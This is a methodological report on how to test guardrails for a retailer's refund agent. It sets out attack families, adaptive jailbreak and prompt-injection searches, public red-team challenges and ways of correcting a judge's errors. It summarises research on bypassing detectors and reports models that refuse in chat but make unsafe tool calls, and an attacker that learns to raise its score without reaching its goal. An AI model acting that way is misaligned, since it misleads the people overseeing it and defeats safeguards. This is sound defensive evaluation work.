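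A test set with few harmless prompts also makes strict guards look better than they are. LlamaGuard-3-1B had the best score on the new prompts, 51.0%, but across the whole test it failed to clear 36% of the harmless ones. The ranking might have looked quite different if each new attack had been paired with a similar harmless prompt.

It is unclear why Qwen3Guard-8B did so much worse on the new prompts. Its developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, but Young could not establish whether they did. The new prompts were also subtler. On average, the ten guards let through 87.3% of the 28 new prompts written in ordinary business language, compared with 7.8% to 24.4% across the harmful categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Young also admits possibly favouring attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Writing new prompts in the old families as well would show how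 much of the drop comes from novelty alone.

### Holding out whole families

Kanwat planned from the start to split the attacks into training and test sets by family. A program generated the attacks by combining settings for several features, such as language, and each combination counted as a family. A written rule reserved certain settings for the test set, including every language except English and Spanish. The paper discloses that, after a first round of results, Kanwat also divided the pools of reusable sentences in half so that test attacks shared neither a family nor those sentences with the training attacks.

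The target, set in advance, was for the trained guard to let through at most 10% of attacks from held-out families. The original guard let through 75.0% of these attacks, and three trained versions let through between 0.8% and 1.6%. Testing only on the training families would have missed the weakness of the pattern list mentioned earlier, which stopped every attack from those families but let through 23.2% of attacks from the held-out ones.

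These miss rates, including the headline figure of about 1%, are for a single gate and cover only harmful requests that the gate catches when nobody alters them. The trained versions caught just 46% to 47% of a sample of unaltered harmful requests, so an attacker facing this guard could often succeed by asking plainly. A test set therefore needs a family of unaltered harmful requests.

Kanwat's split also had a gap, because one feature of the attacks had the same setting throughout the held-out test. In a later search that could change this feature, the attacker got past one trained guard on 47 of 50 items, and 34 of those successes used a setting that was rare in training. The search also adapted to the guard's scores, so the gap may not explain all the successes. Testers should at least record which features they kept constant, because a low rate of successful attacks on held-out families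 is weak evidence of how the guard handles changes to those features.

### Weighting the families

The proportions in a test set usually reflect how easy the attacks were to build. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, acknowledges this: its builders wanted cases that run and that cover every type of risk, so they did not balance the methods of attack. To estimate a rate for real use, the retailer has to weight each family by the share of attacks it expects from it:

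Weighted bypass rate = Σ (expected share of family × bypass rate within family)

The expected shares are partly guesswork. Old disputes suggest how often customers lie about a parcel, but not how often they will hide instructions in a receipt. Kaur points out that a test without failures puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless someone assumes a link between the test attacks and the real ones. The weights make part of that assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. They can't correct for an attack family nobody thought of, which in effect has a weight of zero.

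The retailer should also report results for each attack family separately, since attackers will move to whichever family works best. Averages can also hide differences between models. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Someone choosing a model for long customer chats could pick the wrong one by relying on the single-message results.

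### A sampling plan for the refund agent

The retailer settles on six families. For each, the testers write 20 held-out scenarios for each of the five goals, or 100 per family. The builders get 50 practice attacks, ten per goal, from only four of the six families. The shares and results below are invented, and the results are for an early version of the agent.

| Family | Expected share | Practice attacks | Held-out attacks | Bypasses |
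|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request with a false story | 45% | 50 | 100 | 3 |
| False claim of permission | 25% | 50 | 100 | 8 |
| Pressure over many messages | 15% | 50 | 100 | 4 |
| One false claim split into several | 8% | 0 | 100 | 6 |
| Instructions hidden in an attachment | 5% | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Disguised or encoded wording | 2% | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 600 | 23 |

Most of the false stories and claims of permission come from old disputes, and hired specialists write the hidden instructions. A model may reword a scenario, but the reworded version replaces the original and does not count as another attack. Someone outside the building team keeps the held-out set.

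Every attack has a twin, so there are 200 twins for practice and 600 for the test. For a false claim of permission, the twin comes from a customer whose order record contains a manager's approval. For a split claim, it comes from a customer who received two broken items and reports them separately. The testers also draw 2,000 ordinary honest requests from past records. The 1% limit on false alarms applies to these ordinary requests, because twins are much harder than the usual request. The retailer reports the false alarm rate on twins separately.

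Counting all attacks equally gives a bypass rate of 23 in 600, or 3.8%. Weighting each type of attack by its expected share gives 4.5%. If the testers had used only hidden instructions and disguised wording, they would have found 2 bypasses in 200, or 1%, and missed the agent's worst weakness. If claims of permission doubled to 50% of attacks and the share of plain requests fell by the same 25 points, the weighted rate would rise to 5.75% with no change to the agent.

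This version fails the 0.1% limit by a wide margin. Six hundred attacks are enough to show that it fails, but showing that a version meets the limit would take thousands, even if none got through. The builders now know to start with attacks that claim permission, and they will need new attacks for the retest.

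## Testing with attackers who adapt

The testers wrote the 600 held-out attacks on the refund agent before the test began, so none of them could change after a refusal. A real customer who is refused can come back the next day with a better story. The retailer's claim covers up to 20 conversations per attacker, so a test of that claim needs attackers who learn from one conversation to the next.

### What a fixed list misses

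A fixed list contains attacks that worked on earlier systems. Developers can train a new system on those attacks, or on similar ones, and its score will improve even if it is no harder to break with a new kind of attack.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this gap in tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in January 2025 as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and files the agent reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, then developed new attacks for this model. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent.

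The red-teamers developed their attacks on a random subset of the agent's tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, so the 81% does not come from fitting an attack to the test tasks. The retailer can do the same by letting attackers practise on some orders and counting bypasses on others.

Newer models also fail more often against attackers who adapt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising the requests succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5. An automated attacker that revised its prompts based on the models' replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

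Attackers did not always need to adapt. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback succeeded on 7.6% of requests, almost as many as the adaptive search (8.8%). A fixed list of plausible lies can therefore be a harder test than a fixed list of disguised text. Franco's rates cover only the models' own refusals, because the study did not include the filters and monitoring that products add.

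Developers still publish results from fixed lists of attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an automated attacker for agents. It notes that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from one public competition, while its own attacker adapts to the same scenarios.

### Twelve defences, tested again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), which tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, a model trained to resist prompt injection failed 2% of the time on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of the time against an adaptive search.

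Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors, which do the same job as the retailer's gates. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search succeeded in 90% or more of scenarios against three of them and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. It succeeded in every scenario when there was no detector. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would remain even this robust if they were tuned to an acceptable false alarm rate.

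The results also depend on the main model. With GPT-5 Mini instead, the search succeeded in 49% to 81% of scenarios with a detector and 75% without one. This is another reason not to rely on a detector's rate measured on someone else's system.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test cannot prove a defence robust and can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A bypass rate is still useful because it measures how often a stated kind of attacker succeeds with a stated budget. If a retailer's testers find no bypass, the retailer has learned only that those testers did not find one with the budget they had.

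### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break it. The retailer might object that nobody will rent a computing cluster to steal $300.

But most of the successful attacks took few queries. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Against the four detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 21 and 46 queries, compared with 13 when there was no detector. That increase is too small to deter an attacker who can automate the queries.

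Only one attacker has to find an attack that works, because others can often reuse it. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) saved the attacks from 62 successful runs and replayed them unchanged. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model and 11.8% on a different model. The same-model rate is more relevant to customers who share a working story online, since they all deal with the same refund agent.

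CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around.

The objection is stronger about feedback, because the search in the study of 12 defences received the detector's confidence score after every try, whereas a customer sees only the agent's reply. The retailer can also limit the number of tries. The median successful search against PIGuard took 46 queries, more than double the 20 conversations in the retailer's claim, although an attacker might open several accounts.

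The retailer therefore needs two tests. The first follows the limits in the claim and produces the bypass rate. The second gives the attackers more access and more tries, to find weaknesses the first would miss. If an attack succeeds only in the second test, the testers should replay it from an ordinary account. If it works there within a conversation or two, the limit of 20 protects the retailer only until someone shares the method.

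### Access, feedback, budget and stopping rule

An adaptive test has more settings than a fixed one, and each can change the result. The first to record is the attacker's access to the model. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's numerical scores and those who see only its output. The result also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence's design. Their search succeeded against one defence, MELON, 76% of the time without a description of how it worked and 95% with a full one.

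Jain and colleagues measured the effect of feedback in a benchmark where one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and normally sees its earlier attempts, the replies and the scoring feedback. On three scenarios, the researchers also ran attackers that could see none of this. Attackers with the history won 13 of 36 runs, and attackers without it won none of 36, although both had up to 15 rounds.

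The defending model's memory also affects how often attacks succeed. In the standard set-up, the model treats every round as a new conversation. When it could remember earlier rounds, the same attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. The retailer's test should therefore give the gate exactly as much of a customer's history as it will have in use.

Attackers also succeeded more often with a larger budget. The table shows the share of runs that the attackers had won by the end of each round, with 315 runs against each model.

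| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that ended after one round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, which the researchers chose to limit computing costs, so the last row isn't a ceiling. (In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues give somewhat higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

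Franco found a different pattern, in which about half of the successes against Fable 5 came at the first step of the search and later steps added less. But each step could try several prompts, and the search ended after three steps, so the result doesn't show what a longer search would have found. A tester should report attack success at several budgets instead of assuming that either pattern will hold for the refund agent.

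The stopping rule determines what a success rate means. Jain and colleagues stop a run at the first success or after round 15, so their rates give the share of runs in which the attack succeeded within 15 rounds, not the chance of success per try. The rule should also cover runs that end early for other reasons, as 13 of the 945 did. The overall success rate is 11.4% if all 13 are counted as failures and 12.8% if all are counted as successes. That difference is small here, but it would be large for a retailer trying to show a rate below 0.1%.

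For the refund agent, each attacker works on one order within the limits set in the claim and sees only the agent's replies. The run ends at the first wrongful payment or after the last conversation. The builders do not change the gate during the test.

If developers change a guardrail after testing it, the attackers need to adapt again. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defending models' instructions about which parts of a document to trust, then ran the attacker on six scenarios. The attacker's overall success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios where the attacker falsely claims authority, it fell from 23 wins in 90 runs to none. In a scenario about leaking a password, the attacker won 18 of 45 runs both before and after the change. A retailer that fixed its weakness to false claims of permission and retested only those could easily overestimate how much it had fixed.

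### Programs and people as attackers

In an automated search, a program writes an attack, reads the result and tries again. Its main strength is that the retailer can run the same attacker overnight against every new version of the agent and compare the results. The search needs a reliable automatic score to guide it, and computing costs add up. The 945 runs in *Adaptive Adversaries* took an average of 6.6 minutes each, or about 104 hours. Franco dropped one type of attack on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

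Human red teams are better than automated search at finding new ideas and at understanding what a business would plausibly do. They are also slower and very uneven in skill, and their tests are harder to repeat. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all.

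The comparison favours the human participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it, while the search got a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search did, and the other two broke fewer than the search. A retailer that hires one good tester should expect a success rate closer to 75% than to 100%.

Using several different attackers also helps. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they had three times as many runs. It would make sense for the retailer to run automated attackers on every version and pay people to attack the system before a major release, or whenever the automated attackers stop finding anything.

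### A synthetic test set and a public challenge

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers against both fixed prompts and attackers who adapt. These guardrails check users' prompts and the model's answers, and Anthropic trained them on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time against one with them.

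In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. To pass all eight levels, participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass them all and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across all the questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed them all in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

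The synthetic test measured how often prompts from one particular set worked, while the challenge measured whether anyone could find a method to get the system to answer all eight questions. The system did well on the synthetic test but failed the challenge.

The definition of a successful attack matters too. An earlier Anthropic bug bounty, which offered up to $15,000, also required a universal jailbreak. This disappointed Willison, who thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic reasoned that someone building a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. That reasoning doesn't apply to the retailer, which has to count every wrongful payment because a dishonest customer needs only one refund.

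The bounty also exposed a software error that let the model continue its answer briefly after a classifier had flagged it. The report of this error at first looked like a universal jailbreak (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The researchers did not count it against the classifiers, but at the refund desk it would count as a bypass. Testers should attack the whole system as customers will use it, including the code that acts on the gate's decision.

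### Why hours survived are not a bypass rate

One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours does not establish a very low failure rate, because hours do not measure how many attempts the participants made or how good those attempts were. The number of hours is also uncertain. For the earlier bounty, Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

Total hours across many people also don't show how long any one person kept trying. The 339 participants in the public challenge averaged about 11 hours each. If an attack takes one skilled person 30 hours to find, a thousand people who each give up after ten hours could log 10,000 hours without finding it.

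Dividing the number of jailbreaks by the number of chats measures how hard an attack is to discover. One universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats is about 0.0003%, but most of those chats were steps in a search. Once someone has found a working method, the next person to use it has a far better chance of success than that.

Competition results can make a guard look harmful. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no detector, and 23.8% succeeded when a detector called PromptGuard protected it. The detector probably did not make attacks easier. The prizes rewarded shorter versions of successful attacks, so people who had found one had a reason to keep submitting variations of it. Participants chose what to submit, so the mix of attempts can differ between challenges.

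Anthropic's successor system has better records, but they have the same limitation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,736 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. Participants took 30 hours to find one "high-risk vulnerability", a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of them found a universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial, the system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic estimates that it requires roughly 1% more computing.

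The test requires detail because an attack can get past a gate and still leave the attacker with poor answers. In one check, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

Cunningham and colleagues convert their result to 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older system, where participants found 13 in 695,000 attempts. The apparent large improvement is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, that many independent attempts would produce about 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems also protected different models.

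Test results for an intermediate version depended heavily on who was attacking it. Participants in the bounty programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic points out that its public challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could update them and investigate suspicious accounts. Hours of red-teaming are still useful evidence of how much effort it takes to find an attack, provided the report describes the red-teamers, the feedback they received and the system they attacked.

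### Signs of a weak attacker

A low success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker is weak. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacking the same three models, GPT-5.4 won 5.4% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8%. In a separate competition where every entrant used the same model, the software around the attacker was enough to change success rates by up to 23 percentage points. The success rates of Anthropic's two Gray Swan attackers differed even more, at 2.68% and 90.93%.

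One sign of a weak test is that the attacking model refuses to attack. Commercial models are often trained not to write jailbreaks, and a refusal can look like a successful defence in the results. Jain and colleagues list such refusals as a limitation of their benchmark. Franco avoided them by using openly available models with their refusal training removed, but changed the attacking model between the tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so some of the difference in results may come from the attacker. The retailer's testers should count how many conversations contain a real attempt to get money, and report refusals separately.

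Another sign is drift, when the attacker stops pursuing the forbidden outcome. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker is supposed to get faulty code approved, but in two of the 13 wins by attackers with a history, it had submitted repaired code, which the defending model reasonably approved. At the refund desk, an attacker might start asking for a refund the customer is owed. Drift can also hide weaknesses, for example if the attacker spends its 20 conversations arguing about delivery times. Nasr and colleagues saw an automated attacker learn to raise its score without achieving its goal, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

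The clearest way to check whether an attack is strong enough to test a guard is to run it with the guard switched off. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any of seven defences or with none, so its failures don't show that the defences work. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

Suppose the retailer runs two automated attackers against the same 100 orders in a test environment where no real money moves. These figures are invented.

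| Attacker | Orders with a wrongful payment, gate off | Orders with a wrongful payment, gate on |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 |

Attacker B's result of zero is almost no evidence of how well the gate works, because B could barely fool the agent without it. Attacker A's result is worse for the retailer but much more informative. The gate stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but six orders still ended in a wrongful payment.

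The retailer can also run each attacker against the early version of the agent, which is known to approve refunds after false claims of permission. An attacker that can't find that weakness in 20 conversations is not ready to test the new version.

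## Deciding which attempts count as bypasses

A tester who reports a successful attack may mean that the gate approved the payment, that money left the retailer's account, or that the attacker ended up with money to spend. In the retailer's test of 1,000 attacks, the gate approved 20 payments and the hard rule let five through. If one of those five went to a card that the customer had since closed, and the bank sent the money back, the success rates under the three definitions are 2%, 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively.

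The retailer's claim is about money leaving its account, so its bypass rate is 0.5%. The returned payment counts as a bypass because the same story would have worked with an open card. The gate's approvals are also worth recording because they show how much the system depends on the hard rule, but they can't replace the count of payments, since money can also leave without the gate's approval.

| What happened | Gate approved | Money left | Attacker gained | Bypass |
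|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate approves $900 and the cap refuses it | Yes | No | No | No |
| The gate approves a $300 refund that the firm does not owe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gate blocks a wrongful payment, but a software fault sends it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrongful refund goes to a closed card and comes back | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent promises a refund and never sends it | No | No | No | No |

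### Checking the ledger before the transcript

The most reliable way to tell whether money went out is to check the ledger, the system's own record of payments. The testers wrote down the facts of each order in advance, so after each conversation a short program can compare the payments with what the firm owed. The program should wait until any delayed payments have gone through, and the testers should reset the accounts between attempts.

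A transcript is less reliable because a model's words and actions can differ. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, with and without tools. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when ordinary tools were available. *Mind the GAP* (2026) had already found such a gap in every frontier model it tested.

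In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the refusal and the tool call came from separate runs. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a more misleading case, in which a model makes the call and then declines the request in its final reply. A judge that reads only that reply would record a refusal.

Gupta and colleagues scored the tool calls with 20 fixed rules, such as one that fires when a required approval is missing. The rules also fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so a deterministic check can still be wrong. They check the call rather than its result, so at the refund desk they would count a $900 request as a bypass even if the cap refused it.

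Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, a model judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation, but it scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring sheet had no suitable category. The pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores.

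Checking the final state of a database would avoid this problem, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, it can't show where a conversation went wrong. The retailer therefore uses the ledger to count bypasses and keeps the transcripts to explain them.

### The gate-bypass rate

Some gates can send a doubtful case to a person instead of approving or blocking it. For these gates, *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate-bypass rate, which counts cases where an attack makes the verdict less severe while the gate's reported confidence stays at 0.7 or higher. The paper assumes that the system sends any verdict with confidence below 0.7 to a human reviewer, so confident errors are the ones that escape review.

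The study compared eight systems on four tasks, using 50 attack variants from 13 families and 64,478 calls. The researchers could calculate the gate-bypass rate only for JEV, a commercial model that answers preset questions with probabilities, because it was the only system that computed its own confidence. Without an attack, JEV flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. The strongest attack against it on this task loosened 19 of those 79 verdicts, moving 12 from "block" to "review" and seven to "pass".

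Only one of the 19 verdicts kept a confidence of at least 0.7, and it was one of the 12 that went to review. The gate-bypass rate was therefore 1 in 79, or 1.3%, while the ordinary attack success rate was 7 in 79, or 9%. None of the seven passes was confident, so a reviewer would have received them all. (On the same attack, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had flagged.)

Despite its name, this rate does not measure bypasses as the retailer defines them. It can include cases that a reviewer later blocks, and Li and colleagues did not record what the guarded assistant would have written after a pass. They note that a pass under this attack may not be a mistake, since answering the altered request could be harmless. Both rates also leave out the 21 harmful requests that JEV passed without any attack.

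The low figure also depends on the reviewers. JEV flagged 27% of the harmless requests in the same test, although the benchmark's builders chose these to resemble harmful ones. A retailer whose staff can review 100 requests a day might not have time to look closely at the seven that matter.

Li and colleagues also resent each unaltered request to see whether the verdict changed without an attack. On this task, JEV changed 1.0% of its verdicts, and the five general-purpose models changed 4.8% to 8.6%. An attack that appears to succeed 5% of the time against one of the general-purpose models may therefore have had no effect.

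### What a bypass is worth to the attacker

An attack elaborate enough to pass the guardrails can also confuse the model, as defenders sometimes hope, and leave the attacker with poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4 lose more than half its accuracy on science questions under one attack, but newer models lose much less.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. For each jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They measured the loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

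Relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, a drop of 20.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Two-thirds of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from one benchmark about DNA cloning, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about three points on average.

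Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so these averages describe what would happen if the jailbreaks did. One automated attack, however, evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of the three guarded models by less than 5%.

The study covers one family of models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Agents may lose more performance than the study found. In a preliminary test of nine jailbreaks on longer research tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% of its score on average. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety argument should not rely on jailbroken models giving poor answers unless someone has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. This hardly matters at the refund desk, because a muddled conversation doesn't reduce the value of a $300 refund.

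### Scoring severity separately

Bypasses can differ greatly in the harm they do. Oathout and colleagues give each conversation one score for what the user asked for and another for how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. For the second score, they ask what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets working code still has to find a target, and one who gets only an explanation has to write the code as well.

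The two scores together determine whether a finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). A working scanner for security holes is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool.

The retailer could count each bypass once but also grade it by the amount lost and how easily other customers could repeat the method. A $480 refund obtained with one simple lie would then rank above a $15 overpayment that took 18 conversations to get.

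### When judges disagree

Testers can't settle every case by checking the ledger. A human tester may invent a story about an order whose facts nobody recorded, and some forbidden outcomes, such as dangerous instructions, exist only as text. In these cases a judge has to decide whether the attempt counts as a bypass. Testers often use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive.

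*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues) measured how often such judges agree. An automated attacker held 15 conversations with three leading models, each up to ten rounds long. The same three models then scored each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across the 112 scored rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave identical scores 59.8% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 51.8%, and Claude and Gemini 40.9%.

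These rates may understate how well the judges spot jailbreaks. Most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal was hard or soft, which would not change a count of bypasses. The judges were unanimous on all four cases that the study counted as jailbreaks. But four cases in 15 conversations are too few to establish how reliable the judges are, and the study had no human labels to check them against.

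The two published accounts of *ADVERSA* also differ on what the judges read. In the conference paper, they read the whole conversation, but in the preprint by Owiredu-Ashley (2026), also titled *ADVERSA*, they read only the current reply. A retailer should record which of these its judges read, because a judge that reads one reply at a time can easily miss a false claim split across several messages.

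Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 model outputs that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and found only 1,437 harmful, about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts give 22%.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs, and on some types of request they were almost unanimous but wrong.

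That is a hard test, since it contains only outputs that one judge had already flagged, and the judges were older open models. But it shows how false positives can distort a comparison of attacks. One attack generates up to 10,000 outputs per request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them, so it has many chances to benefit from a false positive. On one model, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

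For the same reason, the retailer should not use its gate's model as the judge. Every possible bypass is a payment that the gate has approved, and the same model would probably approve many of these payments again.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Testers can correct the bypass rate that a judge reports if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real bypasses that the judge marks as bypasses, and specificity is the share of failed attempts that it marks as failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set, a group of cases that people have also labelled.

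The judge's reported rate is made up of the real bypasses it catches and the failures it wrongly marks as bypasses:

Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

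Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 marks 3% of the retailer's attempts as bypasses. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would mark 30 as bypasses, about 10 correctly and 20 by mistake. It would also miss about one real bypass.

Most of the judge's mistakes come from the large number of failed attempts. When real bypasses are rare, a judge that mislabels only 2% of failed attempts will count more false bypasses than real ones. The corrected rate therefore depends heavily on the judge's exact specificity. The table assumes that the retailer estimated specificity by having people label 200 failed attempts.

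| Failures wrongly marked as bypasses, out of 200 | Specificity | Corrected bypass rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.96 | −1.2% |

Two fewer mistaken labels can double the estimate, two more can reduce it to zero, and with eight mistakes it becomes negative, which is impossible for a rate. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the corrected rate only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

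*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty came from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

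The retailer's 0.1% limit is far below what such a judge can measure. With a specificity of 0.98, a system with no bypasses would appear to have 20 in 1,000 attempts, and a system at the limit would appear to have about 21. When the observed rate is below 1 − specificity, the formula gives a negative result. Researchers usually replace it with zero, but that zero does not show that the system had no bypasses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made this replacement for a judge with a specificity of 0.968 whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

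The formula also fails when the judge is no better than chance, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. In an extreme case, the ordering agent's pass-or-fail check reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and no correction could have recovered them from a reported rate of zero.

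The calibration cases also have to resemble the test cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack and with the model under attack, so a specificity measured on ordinary chats may be wrong for attack transcripts. The retailer should draw its calibration cases from the test itself and check whether the judge does worse on some attack families.

### Checking by hand

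When bypasses are rare, removing the false ones is better than estimating how many there are. In the example, someone would need to read only 30 transcripts to find that about 10 are real. This takes a few hours at most, and the result no longer depends on the judge's specificity.

The other 970 attempts may still contain bypasses that the judge missed. The retailer can check a random sample of 200 and scale up what it finds:

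Estimated bypasses = confirmed bypasses + unflagged attempts × share of bypasses in the sample

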